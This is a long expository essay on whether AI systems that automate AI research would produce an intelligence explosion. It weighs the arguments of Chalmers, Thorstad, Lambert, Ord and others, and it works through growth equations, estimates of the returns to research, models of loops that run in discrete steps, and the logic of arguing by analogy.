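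Neither Yudkowsky nor Chollet is fully convincing on the historical record. Yudkowsky cited the exponential growth of world GDP against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress linearly, but GDP grows partly because the population does, and it doesn't measure discovery. He broadly accepted Chollet's account of recent science, in which extra effort brought poor returns, and blamed human bureaucracy. Chollet's evidence has a different gap, because science gained researchers when societies chose to train and pay them. A discovery in physics didn't quickly produce more physicists or make existing ones think better. The record is therefore good evidence that extra effort brings poor returns, but much weaker evidence about a process whose results supply the extra effort.

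Chollet's premise that AI systems are "hyper specialized" was fair in 2017, when he gave Go and image classification as examples, but general-purpose models have made it out of date. They have not weakened his point about bottlenecks. He later designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests how well a system adapts to tasks it hasn't seen. According to Willison, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computing power. The Decoder reports that Chollet credits methods that let a model change its own state while it works on an unfamiliar problem.

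### Growth that has to last

Thorstad does not contest Chalmers's first premise, that there will be AI before long. He mainly disputes the third, the step from AI+ (beyond any human) to AI++ (far beyond that). This step requires rapid growth to continue through many rounds of improvement, and he gives five reasons to doubt that it would.

Thorstad first argues that anyone who predicts sustained explosive growth needs unusually good evidence. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same gain would take twenty. Most people would consider that fast, but in one of Bostrom's models it takes under eighteen months. Fast growth also tends to stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960, it reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations now expects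 it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad doesn't claim to have proved sustained explosive growth impossible.

The harder-ideas effect counts against the proportionality thesis, on which the third premise depends, because a designer who is 10 per cent better may no longer produce a successor that is 10 per cent better. Thorstad regards the effect as a feature of the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AIs wouldn't remove it. He grants that it may not matter much to a process that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", so it does little to weaken Chalmers's second premise, the step from AI to AI+. Even over a longer stretch, better and more numerous AI researchers might more than make up for the growing difficulty.

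One slow step can hold up all the rest, so bottlenecks cast doubt on the words "soon after" in the second and third premises. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a version of this. A researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are productive. The chance of a productive choice is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When productive ideas are very rare, a researcher who always chooses the best hypothesis (*β* = 1) advances about ten times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time (*β* = 0.1). More intelligence can't widen that gap, because *β* can't exceed 1, and each test takes both researchers equally long. In the simulations, the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in a setting with slow physical tests and 9.4 in a digital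 setting where each test took a hundredth as long.

The limit of ten comes from setting the ordinary researcher's *β* to 0.1, and nobody in Luuk's model can invent a quicker test. Luuk also concedes that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, although its largest experiments still take a long time.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that physical constraints limit how far the third premise holds. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but a flameproof suit won't save you from one. A limit supports the sceptic only if it is close to current levels. Thorstad also relied on a slowdown in hardware, which is out of date in one respect, because total computing capacity is growing quickly.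 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists data from the research group Epoch AI in which global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Companies now buy far more chips, even though transistors may be shrinking more slowly.

The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. This again weakens the proportionality thesis, as well as Chalmers's second premise, which relies on getting smarter systems by extending a method that already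 works.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend entirely on the scale. In the Elo ratings used in chess and Go, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that does rise exponentially, and said that none had appeared. METR has since produced one. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, and *AI 157 burn the boats* puts it at 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This growth doesn't establish the proportionality thesis, since companies were also spending exponentially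 more on chips and staff.

Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Even if small differences in ability had huge effects then, they may not after fifty rounds of improvement. In Bostrom's equation, intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further progress. If effort is proportional to *I* and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential (d*I*/d*t* = *cI*). To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that difficulty falls as 1/*I*, which changes the equation to d*I*/d*t* = *cI*² and makes *I* reach infinity at a finite date.

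Bostrom justified the assumption by supposing that AI systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort behind them. Thorstad answers that hardware gains aren't gains in intelligence, and that effort was far from constant, since by the 2010s each doubling of chip capacity took eighteen times as much research as in the early 1970s. This removes the support for Bostrom's version but doesn't rule out a shorter burst. AI could make AI research ten times faster for three years, which would be an enormous change, without satisfying what Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis.

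### What each turn loses

In the 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert, a practitioner, argues that recursive self-improvement needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He thinks AI models are already becoming central to how companies build the next models, but that friction breaks all three conditions. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

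Part of the friction comes from the kind of research that is easy to automate. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's prediction error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people or better at building models. Lambert says that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, people had great hopes for "AutoML", software that searches automatically for good model designs, but it never changed his job. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that companies could automate AI research completely and still not get a system that is superintelligent at everything.

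People also slow progress. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. The politics of large budgets are another obstacle. Today's automated improvements use less than $1 million of computing a day, and he thinks it unlikely that any company would let AI systems experiment on their own with billions of dollars' worth of computing.

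Losses slow a compounding process, but they don't stop it unless they grow. Suppose each generation of AI would be 10 per cent better at research than the last, but friction always cuts that gain to 7 per cent. The fiftieth successor is then about 29 times as good as the first machine instead of 117 times, and growth is still exponential. Lambert therefore has to show that losses get worse as the effort gets bigger, and he argues that they do because more agents and more computing bring more repetition. His examples make that plausible for teams with human managers. They are less convincing for a future in which AI systems manage the work, because his only support there is his expectation that the problem will recur.

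Some evidence already appears to conflict with Lambert's forecast. Salvaggio reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they used to in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR attached substantial uncertainty to this estimate. A doubling of the pace is a departure from linear progress, but it could be a one-time increase. Lambert predicted that better engineering would bring a fixed improvement in how fast companies can experiment.

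### What counts as the "self"

Anthropic announced that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged, but Salvaggio questions whether this means the model is improving itself. Somebody or something has to supply the signal that marks a change as an improvement, and revise that signal when it stops working. He argues that present models can't do this equally well at every level of their own development. They have improved most at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and training can reward the model for getting it right. That doesn't show they have improved at the other things their development would require.

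The answer depends on what counts as the self. The loop isn't closed if the self is only the model, because people still provide much of the judgement. If the self is the whole company, including its staff and machines, there clearly is a loop, but firms have been improving themselves for centuries. Salvaggio's question helps make claims about self-improvement more precise, but it doesn't settle whether the company's progress will accelerate, since a loop that includes people can speed up too.

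He also compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because agents that share the same training tend to converge on the same ideas and produce noise without fresh variety. The comparison supports his case less than he intends, since audio feedback is a runaway process that stops growing only when the amplifier reaches its limit. An AI that runs experiments also gets new information from outside itself, even from a failed training run, provided it takes notice of the result.

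An AI trying to improve itself might not notice when an approach has failed. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents handled the engineering but didn't change course when an approach had obviously failed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found similar limits in his own research, but he doesn't base his argument on them because they could soon disappear.

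He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while humans keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He expects that work to set the pace of progress. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. He says they release software moderately faster but still need engineers, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. He also worries that researchers who consult similar models will have similar ideas, so the field will learn less even if each researcher produces more.

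Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, draws the opposite conclusion from the public evidence. He sees a more than 60 per cent chance that AI research and development will be possible with no human involvement by the end of 2028, a view he says he holds reluctantly. If he is right, the bottleneck that Narayanan describes would disappear, but research problems could still get harder and large experiments would still take time.

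## The view that it depends on the returns to research

Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's objections to it both concern how much further progress each gain makes possible. Economists have a standard equation for this, and many people who now model recursive self-improvement start from it. They use it to work out what would have to be true for the loop to compound, then look for measurements to check whether it is.

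### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise an economy's productivity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how modellers have adapted it to AI. With a caret marking a power, it reads:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. In Jones's original, it was the technology of the whole economy.
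- d*A*/d*t* is the rate of progress, the amount by which *A* rises per year.
- *L* is research labour.
- *λ* (lambda) captures the duplication loss. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41 per cent more.
- *β* (beta) captures the harder-ideas effect. If it is 0, the same team can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. The higher it is, the faster that percentage falls as *A* rises.
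- *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

If the number of researchers stays the same and *β* is above zero, percentage growth keeps slowing. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because a growing population supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them instead. Suppose that AI systems do research as well as people and do all of it. The amount of labour is then the computing power *C* that runs them, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

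d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If nobody adds any chips, *C* is constant and whether progress accelerates depends on the exponent of *A*, which Ord calls *r*. Every gain in efficiency makes the next idea harder to find, which slows growth through *β*, but it also lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, which speeds growth through *λ*. Since *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, which puts *r* above 1.

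Small differences in *r* matter enormously in the end, but hardly at all at first. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously:

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The right-hand column follows the formula (1 − *t*/5)^(−5), which goes to infinity at five years, while the left-hand column follows (1 + *t*/5)^5, which stays finite. After one year the two differ by about a fifth, much less than the spread among published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. Even the slowing case gives a 32-fold gain after five years, which means reaching the same ability with 3 per cent of the compute.

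Ord thinks people who use such models mean only that the curve could fit for a while, and that capability might rise a great deal even in a short time. That period could be quite short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets the first doubling at about 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly better software doubles training efficiency. If *r* were 1.2, each doubling would take 13 per cent less time than the one before, and the whole infinite series would take just under three years.

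The substitution *L* = *C* × *A* is convenient because it avoids measuring intelligence. But it describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same ability, much like Karnofsky's duplicates. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* separately considers gains from systems that need less compute to run and gains from training methods that produce a more capable system from the same compute. For the second kind, the modeller also has to decide how much labour a more capable researcher is worth, and there is no agreed way to do this.

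This simple version of the equation also leaves out any ceiling on *A*, the time it takes to train a new model, and the computing power that experiments need. It keeps *λ* and *β* constant, however far *A* gets from the range in which people have measured them.

### Estimates from past research

When research effort and its results have both grown at steady percentage rates for a long time, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of the results divided by the growth rate of the effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to judge whether the loop would explode. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, this suggests that *λ* is larger than *β* and the returns look strong enough. Many authors call this ratio *r*. It is a different number from Ord's exponent, also called *r*,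 though both are above 1 in exactly the same cases.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, provides the best-known measurements. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, so the ratio of productivity growth to research growth was about 0.27. The paper's central estimate, by a slightly different method, is 0.32, with *λ* assumed to be 1 and *β* about 3.1. If AI research had the same returns, the loop would slow down quickly. A doubling of efficiency would double the AI workforce, but the percentage growth rate would fall to less than a quarter of its previous level.

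Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the same figures and got a similar ratio, about 0.25. They also found that effort and productivity rose so nearly in step that 67 yearly figures are only about as informative as three for telling *λ* and *β* apart. They couldn't statistically rule out that *λ* is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Few people believe that, but anyone who relies on the figure of 0.32 is relying on a prior belief that research drives productivity, which the data do little to support.

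Part of the trouble is deciding what to count as research. Bloom and his colleagues measured it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. They had also hoped to study the falling price of light but gave up because so many kinds of research contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs.

Software should be a better guide to AI, and Erdil and colleagues had their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its contributors update it often and test each change on a shared network of computers before accepting it. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests per day. They measured results by converting gains in playing strength into savings in computing time, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling. They estimated *λ* at 0.39 and *β* at 0.48, a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of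 0.15.

That makes the exponent *r* about 0.92, which is just below 1, so growth would slow. If AI research followed the same pattern, each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate by 28 per cent because new ideas would be harder to find, but the doubled workforce would restore most of that loss. Each doubling would take only 6 per cent longer than the last. After a thousandfold gain, efficiency would still be growing at more than half its original percentage rate. An exponent below 1 can therefore still allow a very large and fairly fast change, and given that standard error, a value slightly above 1 wouldn't be surprising.

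The chess data also show a weakness in the shortcut. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the testing effort by 23 per cent, so simple division gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. Much of the difference arises because neither grew steadily. For example, efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers introduced a small neural network to judge positions.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run figure for progress each. They counted the authors of papers on the subject as the effort:

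| Field | How often efficiency doubled | Middle estimate of *λ*/*β* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and reward), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning problems), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

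All four middle estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the SAT solver data is some of the weakest. The researchers derived the doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling for chips with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. With so little data, the results also depend on the researchers' starting assumptions.

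These figures may make a compounding loop look more likely than it is. While the number of authors in computer vision was growing, so was the computing power available for their experiments. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, dividing total progress by the growth in authors alone overstates the returns to human effort. A loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth in computing power.

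Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the returns to research for language models as well as vision and reinforcement learning. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the uncertainty is again very large, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the measures of effort and results very imperfect and want experiments to replace them.

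Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also looked at the historical returns in a 2025 report on whether automated AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite both them and Erdil's team as finding that accumulated ideas alone would not keep software progress accelerating, which in the notation above means that 1 − *β* is below 1. Acceleration would need the extra labour that better AI supplies.

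### Adding up the loops

Better algorithms affect later progress by more than one route. Cunningham and colleagues draw each route as a chain of arrows between boxes and give each arrow an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along a route to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the routes to get the strength of the whole loop. If the sum is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining.

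Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.3 per cent. The route through AI capability then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If existing knowledge also helps discovery directly, with an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 1.1. Progress accelerates because the total exceeds 1, although neither route would be strong enough alone. Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case, in which the direct route has a strength of 1 − *β* and the route through AI labour a strength of *λ*.

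Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough calculation for present systems. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses results from many tests to put models on one scale. From the relation between training compute and index scores, they inferred that algorithms must become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They also assumed that research effort (staff, experiments and AI usage combined) had roughly tripled each year, as algorithmic efficiency had, which makes *λ*/*β* equal to 1.

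These two numbers set the threshold. Further ideas become harder to find as algorithms become more efficient. With a ratio of 1, after a 15 per cent gain in efficiency, it takes 15 per cent more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. So for AI systems to keep the process going by themselves, each extra point of capability has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

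The paper compares the required gain of 15 per cent per point with what Anthropic's engineers have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers surveyed more recently reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 per cent per point over 16 points. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

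Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the figure below 9 per cent. The survey also comes from Anthropic's documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may not be the right distance. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

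The threshold could also be wrong by enough to reverse the answer. The assumed tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The highest estimate the authors list, which covers the whole training process, is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

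The calculation is useful mainly for identifying the numbers that matter. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much faster algorithms improve when models become more capable.

AI companies could remove much of the uncertainty, since they hold most of the relevant records. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish:

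- the training compute of models released since 2024, so that outsiders can estimate how fast algorithms are improving
- efficiency gains at several sizes of model, because a method that helps a large model may do little for a small one
- yearly spending on research, with a price index to go with it, since chips get cheaper quickly and researchers don't
- how that spending divides between staff, experiments, data and running AI systems for research (for the last of these, there are almost no public figures)
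- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well AI systems do unaided on real training problems
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity
- managers' estimates of how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both

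A loop that passed the test could still stop accelerating, and Cunningham and colleagues model several ways this might happen. For example, a training run might have two stages that each use half the compute, with AI good at improving only the second. Even if AI cut the second stage's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before, so its efficiency could at most double. They call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to do best at improvements that take little compute to test, such as making a model run faster, and less well at inventing new architectures, which take much more.

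Capability may split in the same way. In another version of the model, a narrow ability to improve algorithms feeds the loop, while the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs do not. The loop could then accelerate without similar progress in fields such as medicine or management, if those fields lack training data. The authors consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but add that a narrow system might discover a more general way of learning and so spread its gains to other fields.

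### Loops through chips and money

The calculation above covers only the software loop. AI can also help design chips, and the income it brings in can pay for more of them. An AI company can already buy more computing power as its revenue rises, although outside investors still supply most of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues left out these economic loops partly for simplicity and partly because they expect them to be slower.

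Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Suppose, for example, that a 1 per cent advance in either software or hardware speeds up further progress in that sector by 0.8 per cent and in the other by 0.3 per cent. Neither sector would keep accelerating alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But when both advance by 1 per cent, each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so they accelerate together. With many sectors of different strengths, the equivalent condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1.

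This model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the condition in monetary terms: every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinite growth within six years.

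This is the most striking forecast in the economic literature on the loop, and it depends on two strong assumptions. First, the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't show whether or when that will happen. Second, Davidson and colleagues find that the result survives bottlenecks only if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Someone who thinks the last tasks will be much harder to automate, as Narayanan does, could accept all of the mathematics and still reject the forecast.

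Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements, informed by mathematical work that Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden had not yet published. The loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. One plausible reason is that a second chip factory needs no harder ideas than the first but still takes time to build.

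### Loops that run in steps

In all these equations, improvement is continuous, so a slightly better AI immediately does slightly better research. Ord objects that real loops run in steps. Even the microphone and loudspeaker in Salvaggio's comparison work this way. If they stand 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about that far apart in time. An AI company may have to wait months before a new training method produces a model that can help with the next one.

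The difference is greatest for the most explosive equations. If d*A*/d*t* = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, continuous improvement makes *A* infinite after one year. If the gain instead arrives once a year, *A* is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. This growth is still very fast, but *A* remains finite after any finite number of steps because each step adds a finite amount.

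To get infinite growth by a given date, a loop has to complete infinitely many turns before then, so the time per turn has to shrink towards zero fast enough for them all to fit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in a calculation that Chalmers later used. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

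Even if the time each turn takes shrinks towards zero, the loop may not complete infinitely many turns in a finite time. If the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. The loop completes 83 turns in about five years and more than 12,000 in ten. If the second turn instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and so on, all the turns together take less than twenty months.

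Ord proves that, for a loop like this, growth reaches infinity by some date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The size of the individual gains hardly matters. He compares two loops. In the first, the *n*th turn takes time 1/*n* and multiplies ability by 2^*A*, a very large gain that keeps getting bigger, but ability never becomes infinite. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*^1.01, which is only slightly quicker, and adds just 1/*n* to ability, yet ability does reach infinity.

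Nobody expects training runs or chip factories to take no time. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training, but they don't suggest this could continue forever. Suppose each doubling of speed in Solomonoff's loop had to take at least three months. The loop would reach that floor after four doublings, 3.75 years in. From then on, growth would be ordinary exponential growth, with speed doubling every three months and increasing 16-fold every year.

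In Jones's equation, any *r* above 1 leads to infinity by a definite date. Once the steps have a minimum length, growth can keep speeding up without reaching infinity by any date, and Ord thinks this is the normal case. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), where *t* is the number of months. It would be finite on every date, though people might take the early acceleration as a sign that it was approaching infinity.

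Ord sketches a likely course in four phases:

- Phase 0: people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate itself rises.
- Phase 2: the generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- Phase 3: ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

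The sketch assumes that each turn of the loop improves ability by about the same proportion. Ord finds this plausible but offers no measurement. Good did not state this assumption about returns, and Chalmers made it explicit. If the proportion shrank from turn to turn, growth in phase 2 would be slower than exponential. Ord analyses how often the loop can turn and takes the gain per turn as given, while the modellers who follow Jones try to work out the gain and mostly ignore how long each turn takes.

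The ceiling in phase 3 could be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, which may be far below the limits of intelligence. Progress might also stop earlier, because the right training data is missing or because the AI that started the process is limited in some way. A finite explosion could still be dramatic, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

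An explosion is therefore hard to recognise while it is happening. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the returns at every stage, so a return measured over a year or two is limited evidence, whether it is above or below 1. Strong returns later can make up for weak ones now. Ord suggests watching how the returns are changing and how far the generation time could still fall. He would consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems whose answers a program can check.

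### Intelligence has no natural scale

Measuring returns also requires a scale. Algorithmic efficiency has one, because needing half the compute means the same thing for any model. For intelligence, people disagree about what to count. Chollet, for instance, defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so two systems with the same skills could differ in intelligence. Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking wouldn't determine what numbers to assign them. It wouldn't show, for example, whether the gap between the tenth and eleventh systems is as large as the gap between the first and second.

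As the earlier example of chess ratings showed, the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured, and the choice of measure changes the exponent. Suppose a measure *A* grows exponentially, so that *r* is 1. The logarithm of *A* describes the same machines on the same dates but grows linearly, so its *r* is zero. A sceptic who finds diminishing returns and an enthusiast who finds steady ones could therefore both be describing the same data correctly. The threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation avoids this problem because changing the scale of capability raises one elasticity and lowers the next, leaving their product the same.

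Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity by some date has the same answer on many different scales. If a quantity rises without limit, for example, so does its logarithm. But this doesn't hold when one scale has a maximum and another doesn't. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9 per cent it makes about one in 1,000, and at 100 per cent it makes none, so its average run between mistakes is infinite. That infinity comes from the choice of measure, since the system's score rose by only one percentage point.

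METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, behaves somewhat like this. It could go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in METR's tests, even if the model still learned slowly from new experience or had few original ideas.

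## What a comparison with humans can and cannot establish

The economists' growth models depend on returns to research that nobody has measured well. The comparison with a human researcher who can copy and edit herself is appealing partly because it needs no measurements. It is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have worked out ways to tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones.

### How analogies support conclusions

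In an argument by analogy, a familiar case (the source) and a less familiar one (the target) share some known features. The source also has a further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target probably has it too. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets may have life, because like the Earth they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), uses Reid's argument as an example of an analogy that gives its conclusion very weak support.

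Reid gave no reason to think that the shared features were connected to life. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse required such a reason. In the source, the case we reason from, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature we infer in the target. She also required that nobody had found an essential difference between the two. Physicists once explained heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, and this worked well until they discovered that heat isn't conserved. Conservation was so central to the theory of fluids that Hesse thought the analogy could no longer be used.

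Bartha finds both rules too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways. He knew of no causal link between those similarities and the attraction to points, but the idea was worth testing. Bartha wants a clear connection of some kind in the source, and no critical difference that would keep it from holding in the target. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion, and a modest conclusion can hold despite more differences than a bold one.

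### What follows from the imagined researcher

The human comparison starts from an imaginary case, a researcher who can copy, pause and restore herself. Reid could at least observe the Earth, but nobody has observed such a researcher, so her success has to be inferred from what ordinary researchers do. Applying the conclusion to an AI takes a second inference. Her special powers cause little trouble in that step, since people really can copy, pause and restore a program. The doubtful assumption is that the AI would have the research ability that those powers multiply.

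The easiest conclusion to defend is that self-improvement is possible, and it hardly depends on the imagined researcher. Ordinary people improve AI systems, so an AI with all the skills they use could do the same. This leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI.

A stronger conclusion is that a human-level AI would do at least as well as the enhanced human. This is true almost by definition if "human-level" means as good as she is at every part of research, provided the AI has as many copies and as much equipment as she has. But people also call systems human-level if they match humans on average, or on a particular set of tests. Such a system could fail where she succeeds because it lacks a single skill, so the comparison supports the conclusion only to the extent that the AI has the skills her success depends on.

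The comparison with a human researcher cannot establish the boldest conclusion, that self-improvement would be fast. A large, sudden increase in research labour would probably speed up progress at first, but the thought experiment doesn't specify how much progress further research would bring. It is consistent with rapid, continuing improvement and also with ten thousand copies of the researcher stuck on ever harder problems.

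In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book on analogy, Kenny Easwaran notes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments. People typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough for anything better. AI was such a field in Good's day, but now that there are estimates of the returns to research, even poor ones, an analogy should count for less.

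### Where an AI would differ from her

In some ways the comparison understates what an AI could do, because the researcher keeps many human weaknesses. Yudkowsky (2013) lists a good number of them in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, including the need to sleep and the inability to get the whole brain working on one problem. Perfect copies of the researcher wouldn't need schooling, but they still couldn't do long multiplication quickly in their heads.

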